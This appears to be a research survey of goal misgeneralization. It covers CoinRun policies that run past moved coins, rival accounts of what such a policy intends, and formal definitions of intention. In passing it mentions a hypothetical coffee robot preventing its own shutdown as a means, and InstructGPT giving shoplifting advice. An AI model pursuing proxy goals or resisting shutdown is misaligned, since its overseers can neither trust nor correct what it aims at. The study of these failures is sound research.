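# Goal misgeneralization and what a trained policy intends: weighing rival attributions

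## CoinRun and the rival accounts of what its policy wants

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one its designers intended. In the standard example, researchers trained a program to fetch a coin in a simple video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program generally ran past it and kept going right.

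Nobody disputes that this happened, but the literature describes the program's goal in different ways. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment and concluded in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the program had learned to "move right". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and described the goal in *Goal Misgeneralization* as reaching the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the program as heading for the place where the coin used to be. These are three different goals, but they all lead to the same run across the screen in training, and moving the coin does not distinguish them either.

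Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the worry behind the experiment back to at least 2016. Experimental work on it began with their results, which first circulated in 2021, and the 2022 paper by Shah's group at DeepMind, which supplied the name. Later studies build on both, reusing the games and in one case a trained network.

### Reinforcement learning, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels of the game screen) and picks an action, such as moving or jumping. The game then returns a new screen and a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

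Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the program observes to what it does. In CoinRun, the function is a neural network. Reward shapes the network during training, but the network has no input for reward, so once training stops it runs the same way whether or not getting a coin still produces a reward. "It was trained to get coins" therefore describes the policy's past and leaves open what the finished policy is aiming at, if anything.

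Many algorithms train two outputs. The actor chooses the actions, so it is the policy in the sense just given. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In Langosco and colleagues' network, both outputs sit on top of the same image-processing layers, but the actor does not use the critic's estimate to choose actions. The two can end up favouring different things, so anyone who says what "the agent" values has to specify which output they mean.

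### The game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, an environment built at OpenAI to measure how well policies perform on levels not used in training. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting any obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, touches the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. The later experiments use the version from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which the obstacles are saws, pacing enemies and chasms.

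Langosco and colleagues trained their policy for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin, which sat beside a wall at the end of each level. They used so many levels because Cobbe and colleagues had found that policies trained on fewer than 4,000 overfit substantially, doing much better on familiar levels than on new ones. With 100,000 levels, a policy can hardly get by on memorized sequences of moves and has to learn to deal with saws and chasms in general.

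The coin's position, however, never varied. The policy therefore met a huge range of evidence about how to get over obstacles, but none about whether collecting the coin or reaching the right-hand end earned the reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random reachable spots, the policy could still get past obstacles but mostly failed to collect the coin. Shah and colleagues saw the same with a different training algorithm. In the videos on their companion site, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, the character dodges its way to the end of the level, and time runs out with a reward of zero.

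### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization requires that a policy still act competently after a distribution shift, a change between the situations it met in training and those it meets later. That competence must also serve something other than the designer's goal, which here means whatever the designers wanted the reward to teach.

Shah and colleagues ran two tests on a single agent that show how goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of competence. The agent moves through a 3D landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it can find out by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. Only the second test, in which they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, showed goal misgeneralization. The agent navigated as well as ever but followed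 the bot into one penalty after another, even though its observations included its past rewards, and it scored worse than a random policy would have.

Specification gaming is a different fault, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the policy scores well by doing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, contrasts a flawed specification with one that leaves too much open. CoinRun's reward doesn't have this flaw, because it is given only for getting the coin, and a policy that runs past the coin scores badly.

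Outside toy games, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They guess that training contained few harmful questions and so never separated "be informative" from "be informative when it does no harm". But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, and if they would have preferred the shoplifting tips, the reward was at fault. The output is the same either way, so only the facts of training could settle which diagnosis is right.

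Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also require that the policy still be able to pursue the designer's goal in the new situation; otherwise, its failure is one of ability. They count a policy as able to do a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch, and they call this definition provisional. CoinRun shows why the definition must be provisional. The policy can plainly run and jump around a level, but Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. It is not obvious how much tuning still counts as quick for a network that may first have to learn to pick out the coin.

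None of this yet establishes what the policy intends. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares how well goals and fixed responses predict a policy's behaviour. Shah and colleagues require only that an observer can view the behaviour as solving some task, and they state that several goals may fit and that the model need not represent any of them. This was enough to show that a model can competently pursue a wrong goal, which was their aim. Deciding which wrong goal it pursues requires a list of candidates.

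### Six accounts of one run

A goal ascription is a claim about what a policy is trying to bring about. At least six are live for the CoinRun policy.

- (a) Get the coin. The policy has the designer's goal after all, and something else fails when the coin moves. Perhaps it cannot recognize a coin in unfamiliar surroundings.
- (b) Go as far right as possible. The coin plays no part and merely happens to lie where the policy is heading.
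- (c) Reach the end wall. The target is a thing in the picture, and right is just the direction in which it has always stood.
- (d) Get the coin, in the belief that it is always at the right end. This is the goal of (a) joined to a false belief. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, argue that what an agent intends depends on what it believes, so an account that leaves beliefs out may misname the goal.
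- (e) Several goals that take turns. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network from the Langosco group that had learned to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. With the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and a few distances in the maze helped to predict which.
- (f) No goal, only fixed responses. The policy is then a device, something that a set of triggers and reactions describes better than any aim does.

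The last account has a concrete precedent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a method for training policies as decision trees, which a person can read line by line. In training, one such policy reliably reached a goal square that always lay in the top right corner of a small grid, with lava in a fixed place. Its tree contained nothing about reaching the goal. The policy kept an empty cell on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and did not step into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, though by the distinction above, getting stuck looks more like lost competence. Under either reading, the policy's flawless behaviour in training had made a wall-following rule look like the pursuit of a goal.

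Accounts (b) and (c) name proxy goals, goals that agree with the designer's goal in training and depart from it elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the agreement exact. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the same quantity under the proxy $\tilde R$. A level is non-distinguishing if

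$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training in such a level can never penalize perfect pursuit of the proxy. Ordinary CoinRun levels are of this kind, or near enough, for the coin and the right-hand end.

The definition compares two reward functions, which covers (a), (b) and (c). It is harder to apply to the rest of the list, because (d) has the same reward function as (a) but differs in belief, and (f) has no reward function. The table extends the idea by listing what each account predicts in a training level and in three altered levels, assuming the policy can see what is there and move as needed.

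| Account | Training level | Coin midway, in view but off the route | End wall passable, no coin in the level | Way to the right starts with a detour left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Coin | Runs right, touches coin | Goes to the coin | Searches, or no clear prediction | Takes the detour |
| (b) Far right | Runs right, touches coin | Passes it | Goes through and keeps going | Takes the detour |
| (c) End wall | Runs right, touches coin | Passes it | Stays at the wall or returns to it | Takes the detour |
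| (d) Coin, believed to be at the end | Runs right, touches coin | Passes it, unless seeing it corrects the belief | Searches near the wall | Takes the detour |
| (e) Goals in turn | Runs right, touches coin | Sometimes goes to it, depending on cues | Depends on the active goal | Takes the detour |
| (f) Fixed responses | Runs right, touches coin | Passes it, unless a response happens to hit it | Keeps moving right | Pushes against the barrier |

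The training column is the same for every account, so no amount of success in training favours one over another. Langosco and colleagues built levels with a passable end wall to separate "move right" from "move to the wall". *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, suggests two more ways to separate a rightward goal from an end-of-level goal, which are to start the character away from the left edge or to put the end of the level somewhere other than the right. It also lists a candidate that the table omits, picking up the coin and then going to the end.

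Some accounts are harder to refute than others. If the belief in (d) is so rigid that a coin in plain view cannot change it, the policy will run past moved coins, just as (b) and (c) predict. It should still behave differently from what (b) and (c) predict when it reaches the end and finds no coin. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) shows an agent in about that position, jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. This is hard to reconcile with any version of (d) in which the policy learns from what it sees. Accounts (e) and (f) are hard to refute for a different reason. With enough goals to switch between, or enough separate responses, either can fit any record of behaviour after the fact, so the objection to them has to be that they explain too much.

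### Three kinds of evidence

Behaviour in altered levels is the most direct evidence, and most of the early work relied on it, but it has limits even in principle. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on how well an observer who sees only that behaviour can predict the agent in new environments. In practice, it is also hard to tell whether a policy that fails to reach something doesn't want it or is just bad at getting it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to look inside the network as well in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, and say that there is not yet an established method for attributing goals to such systems.

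Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network, by studying what it represents and what happens when they alter those representations. This evidence does not always match the policy's behaviour. In CoinRun, the critic gives its highest value estimates at the end wall, while the actor's behaviour fits "move right" better.

Training history is the remaining kind of evidence. It shows which goals would have earned different rewards during training, and it may also help predict what an agent will prefer. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on one goal object or on two in sequence, and could predict fairly well from the sequence alone which objects an agent would later prefer.

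The choice between the accounts affects whether a harm counts as intended. Ward and colleagues hold that an agent intends an outcome if that outcome gave it its reason for acting, and that other outcomes are side effects. Suppose the policy smashes a breakable crate that stands between the coin and the end wall. Smashing the crate is a means if the policy wants to reach the wall, but a side effect if it wants only the coin.

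## How the ascribed goal makes a harm a means or a side effect

An action usually has many effects. A policy that smashes through a crate also moves right, gets nearer the end wall and perhaps passes a coin on the way. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of inferring ends from actions, because even someone who knew every effect of an action would not know which ones the agent intended. In Compagno's example, sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer, and it also wins some of them medals. An observer who guesses that they do it to get fit may have stopped too early in the chain (if they want a long life), gone too far along it (if they want to lose weight) or followed the wrong branch (if they want medals). An observer of the CoinRun policy can make the same mistakes, since going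 right comes before reaching the wall, and touching the coin is a separate effect of getting there.

An observer can learn more about what an agent intends by interfering with one effect and checking whether the agent still acts the same way. Compagno suggests blocking the effect. If athletes train as hard as ever after a ban on competing, they weren't training for the medals. Ward and colleagues instead provide the effect without the agent having to act to get it.

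### Getting the outcome for free

In the simplest version of Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the payout. He would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

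Bob knew that the car would burn, so calling the fire a side effect doesn't make it an accident or make Bob blameless. The definition captures only what lawyers call direct intent. They contrast this with indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends.

It does cover means, however. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. The robot intends all of these steps, because it could leave any one of them out of its plan if that step were sure to happen anyway. It need not value staying switched on as an end in itself.

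Ward and colleagues then make two refinements. The first is for agents with several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be worth the money. The definition therefore applies to a set of outcomes, and the test is whether she would choose differently if the whole set were guaranteed whatever she did. No smaller part of the set may be enough to change her choice. This condition excludes the charity's newsletter from what she intends, because she also receives it but it doesn't affect her choice.

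The second refinement covers outcomes that an agent wanted but that happened by luck. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into minefields. Sometimes the signal fails to arrive, but a submarine happens to enter a minefield anyway. The spy wanted that to happen but did not intentionally cause it, so the definition has to specify both the outcome and the circumstances in which it was intentional.

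### The formal condition

The formal version uses a causal model, a set of variables and equations saying how actions and events affect one another. Some variables are up to chance, one is the agent's decision, and others give the agent's utility, a number for how good things are from its point of view. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent follows and $\hat\pi$ an alternative that it could have followed. Let $Y$ be a set of outcome variables, and let $W$ list the circumstances in which each of them comes free. The central condition is

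$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances $W$, the variables in $Y$ still took the values that $\pi$ would have given them. When the inequality holds, the agent loses no expected utility by switching to the alternative, provided it gets those outcomes anyway.

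An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set $Y$ that satisfies this condition and for which removing any outcome from $Y$, or any circumstance from $W$, would make the inequality fail. In Ward and colleagues' main definition, the model is the agent's own picture of the world, which may be wrong.

"The Reasons that Agents Act" proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. An agent therefore cannot intend what it believes it has no influence over. The paper also proves that the outcome must lie on a causal path from the decision to the agent's utility, so anyone who claims that a harm was intended must be able to show how the harm benefits the agent.

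### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition

The condition adapts one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They describe an agent by a utility function and a probability distribution over causal models and circumstances, and they define intention in two steps.

The first step is to identify what the agent intends to affect by comparing the chosen action with alternatives, while holding some variables at the values the chosen action would give them, much as in the formula above. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. He gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and nothing from Sibella's death, so he intends to affect only whether Rufus lives. If each death were worth 50 to him, he would intend to affect both. He might still plant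 the bomb if one of them were going to die anyway, so the definition has to consider sets of variables.

The second step identifies which value of the variable the agent intends to bring about. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies during surgery, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that the agent intends the value with the highest expected utility among those it considers possible.

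Ward and colleagues illustrate two faults in this second step with a recommender system that earns utility when a user keeps watching. It can show something the user likes or something addictive. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest utility, though the system cannot cause it. Under the earlier definition, the system intends the user to watch only in the case where the user falls asleep, because that is the best possible value. The system therefore intends something it cannot influence, and does not intend the ordinary watching for which it chose its recommendations. Under the newer definition, it intends the ordinary watching and does not intend the watching that results from the user falling asleep.

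Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed part of the difficulty. They say it sounds odd to claim that someone who buys a lottery ticket "intends" to win the top prize, and that "hopes" fits better when the result depends on chance. They add that with hopes, it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes, not only the best. That would reduce the second fault but leave the first.

Neither definition specifies which alternatives to compare with the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down one that pays the same and would please his parents. If taking the job is compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it is compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. A policy in a video game has no obvious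 default like "not working", so an analyst has to choose the comparison and defend it.

### A barrier at distance 10

A larger difficulty for CoinRun is that both definitions take the agent's utility and its own causal model as inputs. The story about Bob and his garage specifies these, but rival accounts of a trained policy differ on them. The definitions therefore give different verdicts on a harm for different goal ascriptions, even when the behaviour is the same.

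In a small example, a character starts at the left of a level that ends at distance 12, with a barrier at distance 10. The character can charge or walk. If it charges, it reaches the barrier at time 2, breaks it and continues to the end, using 1 unit of effort. If it walks, it reaches the barrier at time 4 and uses no effort, but it can't get past the barrier while it is intact. Suppose that breaking the barrier does some harm, and that the character charges.

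The first case is a right-seeker, whose utility is the distance it covers minus the effort it spends. Charging gives $12 - 1 = 11$ and walking gives $10$, so it charges. If the barrier were broken from the start, walking would give $12$, which is at least as good as the $11$ from charging. The inequality therefore holds when the broken barrier is the only member of $Y$, but it fails when $Y$ is empty, because $11$ is more than $10$. So the right-seeker broke the barrier as a means of getting further.

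A barrier-seeker, by contrast, wants to reach the barrier's position as early as possible, and its utility is 10 minus its arrival time. Charging gives $8$ and walking gives $6$, so it charges too. With the barrier already broken, walking still gives $6$, so the inequality fails. Fixing both the early arrival and the broken barrier would make it hold, but fixing the early arrival alone would be enough. Since the broken barrier isn't needed, breaking it was a side effect.

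| Agent | Charge | Walk | Walk, barrier already broken | Breaking the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-seeker | 11 | 10 | 12 | Means |
| Barrier-seeker | 8 | 6 | 6 | Side effect |
| Coin-seeker, believes the coin is at the barrier | 8 | 6 | 6 | Side effect |
| Coin-seeker, believes the coin is just behind it | 8 | 0 | 6 | Means |
| Device | No utility | No utility | No utility | Caused, not intended |

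The third agent wants a coin and wrongly believes one is at the barrier. Its utility is 10 minus the time at which it gets the coin, or 0 if it never does. In its model, the figures are the same as the barrier-seeker's, and breaking the barrier is again a side effect. The agent intends to get the coin even though none is there, because Ward and colleagues judge intention by the agent's model and do not require success.

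Suppose the imagined coin is instead just behind the barrier, close enough that the times stay about the same. The agent now believes that a walker would never reach the coin, so charging gives $8$ and walking gives $0$. If the barrier were already broken, walking would give only $6$. If the agent could walk at charging speed but the barrier were intact, walking would still give $0$. Walking gives $8$ only with both the speed and the broken barrier, so the agent intends both, and breaking the barrier has become a means. This assumes a model in which the speed and the breakage are separate effects of charging. Only the agent's belief about the coin's position has changed, by a step or so, so even knowing for certain that a policy wants coins doesn't settle whether it intends to break things on the way to them.

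### The device, and policies that do not plan

The device in the table's last row follows only a fixed rule, such as "charge if there is a barrier in view, and otherwise walk". It breaks the barrier as thoroughly as the others do, but it has no utility to put into the inequality. It therefore intends nothing, and the harm is neither a means to a goal nor a side effect of pursuing one.

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun policies with a model-free method, one that builds no explicit model of the game to plan with. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that this doesn't rule out intention, so it may not be enough to put all the policies in this row. People do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating, and a model-free policy resembles a habit shaped by experience. It chooses an action because, in training,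 that action tended to lead to reward. Ashton and Franklin concede that the policy on its own cannot predict what its actions will do, and conclude that it counts as intentional only when considered together with its training environment.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that intention requires planning, but it helps less with goal misgeneralization. Ashton and Franklin take the agent's aims from its reward function, which in CoinRun would make the coin the aim however often the policy ran past it. For agents that estimate the value of each situation, they also suggest a test based on disappointment, under which an agent intended an outcome if missing it would count as a failure by its own estimates. In Langosco and colleagues' network, those estimates come from the critic. So the aim would be the coin according to the reward function and the end wall according to the critic,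 while the actor, which chooses the actions, may be pursuing neither.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) focuses even less on the trained policy. It restates Ward and colleagues' definition but assesses intent at the level of design, so that an outcome is intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to bring that outcome about. That approach may be right when developers deliberately train a system to deceive. Applied to CoinRun, it would identify the designers' goal, which is not in dispute.

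### Doing without the agent's utility

Ward and colleagues get around the missing inputs with a second definition that relies on behaviour alone. An agent behaviourally intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is fixed in the real environment. This works well in the barrier example. With the barrier open from the start, the right-seeker walks and the barrier-seeker still charges, so an observer who knew neither agent's utility could tell which one had broken the barrier as a means.

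The two definitions provably agree only when the agent chooses the best policy for some utility function under every possible intervention and abandons its default policy only for a strict gain. The paper acknowledges that the behavioural definition may otherwise ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems. The device above is one of them. If the barrier is opened, a device with the rule "charge if there is a barrier in view" starts to walk, as the right-seeker does, so by the behavioural definition it had intended to break the barrier.

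A further test can separate the right-seeker from the device by placing a barrier in view but off to one side, where it blocks nothing. The right-seeker walks past it, since charging would take effort and gain nothing, while the device charges. But a device with a slightly longer rule, "charge if there is a barrier in the way", would also walk past. The behavioural definition requires an agent to adapt well to every intervention, and testing a policy on a few altered levels can show only that it adapts to those levels.

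Watching the policy in its training environment cannot replace altering that environment. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. They construct two models of the world that match on everything an observer could have recorded about the treatments' effects. But once another drug fixes the patient's blood pressure, the better treatment depends on which model is correct. Testing for intention likewise means fixing a variable and asking what the agent would do. So even an observer who knows the agent's utility and has a complete record of the original environment may be unable to tell what the agent intends.

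An observer who does not know the agent's utility can infer less about what it would choose. Bellot and colleagues measure how much better the agent believes one treatment to be than the other, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. An observer can rule out the second treatment only if the lowest value compatible with the data is above zero. In their example, the lowest value is $-0.4$ when the observer knows the utility. It falls to $-0.64$ when the agent pursues a proxy that agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure counts the patient as healthy. With no assumption linking the proxy to the official measure, it falls to $-1$, and the data give no information about which treatment the agent would choose. In CoinRun, the link between the reward and the policy's own goal is itself in question.

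### Did the CoinRun policy intend to get the coin?

Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition to two CoinRun agents. The standard agent, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, did not change its policy when experimenters guaranteed it the coin by placing the coin in front of it, so they infer that it had not intended to get the coin. The other agent, trained with coins in varied positions, goes to the coin wherever it is instead of travelling to the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

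During training, the second agent's coins were always somewhere in the right-hand 20% of the level, according to *coinrun videos*, a page on the companion site to Shah and colleagues' paper. The agent still learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge some limits. A strict test would check every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which is not feasible. Their result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the standard agent to head for the end. It also assumes that the observers and the agent share the same causal model. The agent may still have intended to go right or to reach the wall, although Langosco and colleagues' agent ran straight through a permeable end wall.

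A more basic problem with the test is that the definition requires the agent to get the coin whatever it does, and moving the coin only changes how to get it. The character still has to touch the coin, which may take a jump or a detour.

Putting the coin directly in the character's path does not help either. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that wanted only to go right would run into it, collect the reward and stop, just like an agent that wanted the coin. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* asks whether an agent gets the coin "in passing" or aims for it. It suggests that its own standard agent may have overperformed by 3.63% simply because the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

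A real guarantee would credit the policy with the coin at the start and let the level continue. The policy's behaviour would then probably reveal little about its goal. If nothing on the screen changes, the network receives the same pixels and acts in the same way, whatever its goal. If the coin vanishes from the screen, the policy faces a situation it never met in training, because training levels ended as soon as it got the coin. An agent that cared only about the coin would also have no preference by then between running right and standing still. In their proof, Ward and colleagues break such ties by assuming that the agent returns to a default, but training in CoinRun would not have taught a policy to do that.

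The experiment is still good evidence, for a simpler reason. A policy that wants coins should go and get a nearby coin that it can see and reach, since it gains nothing by waiting. The second agent does this and the standard agent generally doesn't. This argument is about what the policy prefers when it has a choice, and it needs no guarantee, but it does assume that the policy recognizes a coin when it sees one.

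That assumption can fail under account (d), in which the policy seeks the coin but has a false belief about where it is. If the belief is rigid enough, the policy runs past a yellow disc that it does not take for the coin. Under the main definition, it then intends to get the coin, because it would have no reason to run if it were simply given the coin. Under the behavioural definition, it doesn't intend this, because it keeps running when the experimenters move the disc. The two definitions can give different answers for the same run because the observers and the agent no longer share a causal model.

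Ward and colleagues discuss this kind of mismatch, though not for CoinRun. They retell an old philosophical example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. They use the example to interpret a test in which GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this change means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. They offer two other readings. Perhaps GPT-4 had not connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach the user. Or perhaps it understood all along and the added sentence made it give more weight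 to avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach the user.

The same leniency is available for the CoinRun policy, but anyone who defends (d) has to say what the policy's belief about the coin consists of, apart from a tendency to run right. Trinh and colleagues found signs that a CoinRun agent does not represent the coin at all, which counts against such a belief. If nothing in the network stands for the coin, then "it wants the coin and believes the coin is on the right" adds nothing to "it goes right" except a more favourable judgement of what the policy intended.

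## Behaviour in altered environments

The obvious way to test whether the CoinRun policy has the goal of reaching the coin is to move the coin and watch what the policy does. Researchers have run several such experiments, with coins, walls, gems and keys. Each experiment can distinguish between some accounts of a policy's goal but not others, so a result means little unless one knows which accounts predict different behaviour in that experiment.

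### The coin in a random place

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to test account (a), that the policy wants the coin, against account (b), that it wants to go as far right as possible. The agent generally ran past the coin. This happened with ten random seeds, which fix chance elements of training such as the network's initial weights, so the behaviour was not limited to one training run.

It is hard to measure how often the agent ignored the coin, because a CoinRun level is roughly a corridor and an agent running along it will hit many coins whether or not it is pursuing them. To estimate how many coins an indifferent policy would hit, the researchers treated the coin as invisible and worked out how often the agent would run into it anyway.

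"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" counted an episode as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. A policy that ignored coins should do this at the baseline rate. The trained agent did it slightly less often than that, even when every coin in its training had been at the end.

Coins may attract the policy a little, which would fit account (e), on which several goals alternate. But a misplaced coin also changes the network's visual input, which could alter the character's path without attracting it to anything. The scoring method allows another explanation. Episodes in which the character dies or gets stuck don't count as goal misgeneralization, so a policy that became clumsier around misplaced coins would have a lower misgeneralization score without collecting any more of them. Langosco and colleagues measured how often the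 character died or got stuck only in levels of the kind used in training, so their figures can't rule this out. The gap is a good reason not to say that the coin has no effect on the policy, but it is poor evidence that the policy wants the coin.

In their 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder baseline, an agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the random agent got it 55.50% of the time.

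With that many levels, chance would account for only a fraction of a point, so the difference of 3.63 points is real. Armstrong and colleagues' explanation, that the trained agent is better at the game, is plausible, but their comparison can't confirm it because the random mover differs from the trained agent in two ways: it has no interest in coins and it is bad at the game. The invisible-coin baseline is the better control because it removes only the sight of the coin and leaves the agent's skill intact. The two papers' results also can't be compared directly. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the earlier one, and that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the baselines differed.

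The 59% is easier to interpret alongside the result for an agent that does seek coins. That agent was built with a proprietary method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). It explored 50 of the altered levels without receiving any reward, and ACE then produced two reward functions that both fitted the original training, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person selected the coin reward by choosing between two images, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent indifferent to coins would get about 55% on this test, so the standard agent's 59% is much closer to indifference than to coin-seeking. Without these two reference points, 59% could be mistaken for moderate success at collecting coins.

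Single levels can be more informative than the averages. In the level where the standard agent keeps jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent goes back for the coin behind it, which shows that the coin was reachable. In another level, the coin sits close to some monsters. The standard agent stays stuck on the left, but the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters can get near. Hesitating there would make sense for a policy that aimed to get past the monsters, but not for one that aimed only to get the coin.

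The ACE agent also bears on Shah and colleagues' requirement that the policy be quick to tune for the designer's goal. It needed 100,000 further steps, compared with 200 million in the standard agent's training. That looks quick, although the method also had to supply a reward function that could recognize coins.

Together, these results are strong evidence against (a) in its plain form, but they reveal much less about what the policy wants instead. Langosco and colleagues wrote in the conference version of their paper that the random coin test "demonstrates" that the agent learned to move right, and changed the verb to "suggests" in a later version. The weaker verb is better, because a policy that wanted to reach the end wall would also have run past the coin.

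### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, which tests account (b) against account (c), on which the target is the wall. They reasoned that an agent aiming for the wall should stay there, or return after passing through it. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept moving right, even though the network's critic gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall. With no exceptions in 114 trials, the true rate of stopping or returning is unlikely to be above about 2.6%.

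This result is evidence against account (c), but how strong it is depends on how (c) is read. If the policy wants to be at the wall, it should have stopped or turned back, and the result refutes the account. If it wants to reach the wall once, contact satisfies that goal, and (c) implies nothing about what the policy does next. Training did not cover behaviour after contact, because levels ended at the coin beside the wall.

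The test counts against the second version of (c) but doesn't rule it out. An agent that has stopped caring might be expected to stand still or wander at least sometimes, and this one ran right every time. A defender of (c) could answer that an old habit of pressing right takes over after the wall. But that habit would explain the run up to the wall just as well, so the wall would add nothing to the explanation.

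Under account (d), the policy wants the coin and believes it is at the right-hand end. If it believes the coin is beside the end wall, it should look there. It might instead believe that the coin is always further to the right, wherever the character is. This version fits all 114 runs, but only because it makes the same predictions as (b) in every level where the coin is out of sight.

Langosco and colleagues' network has no memory and receives one frame at a time. It can't remember having reached the wall and found nothing, so it could hardly search systematically, whatever its goal. Its failure to search therefore counts less against (d) than a person's would. A coin in plain view tests (d) better than an absent one, because the network can respond to what is on the screen now.

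The permeable wall does not distinguish (b) from account (f), on which the policy has no goal and only fixed responses, because a device that presses right whenever it can will also run through the wall all 114 times. Levels that start with a detour to the left would distinguish the two.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues tested an object's colour against its shape, whereas the CoinRun tests set an object against a direction or a place. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different spot each time, so the agent could not rely on position. They then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

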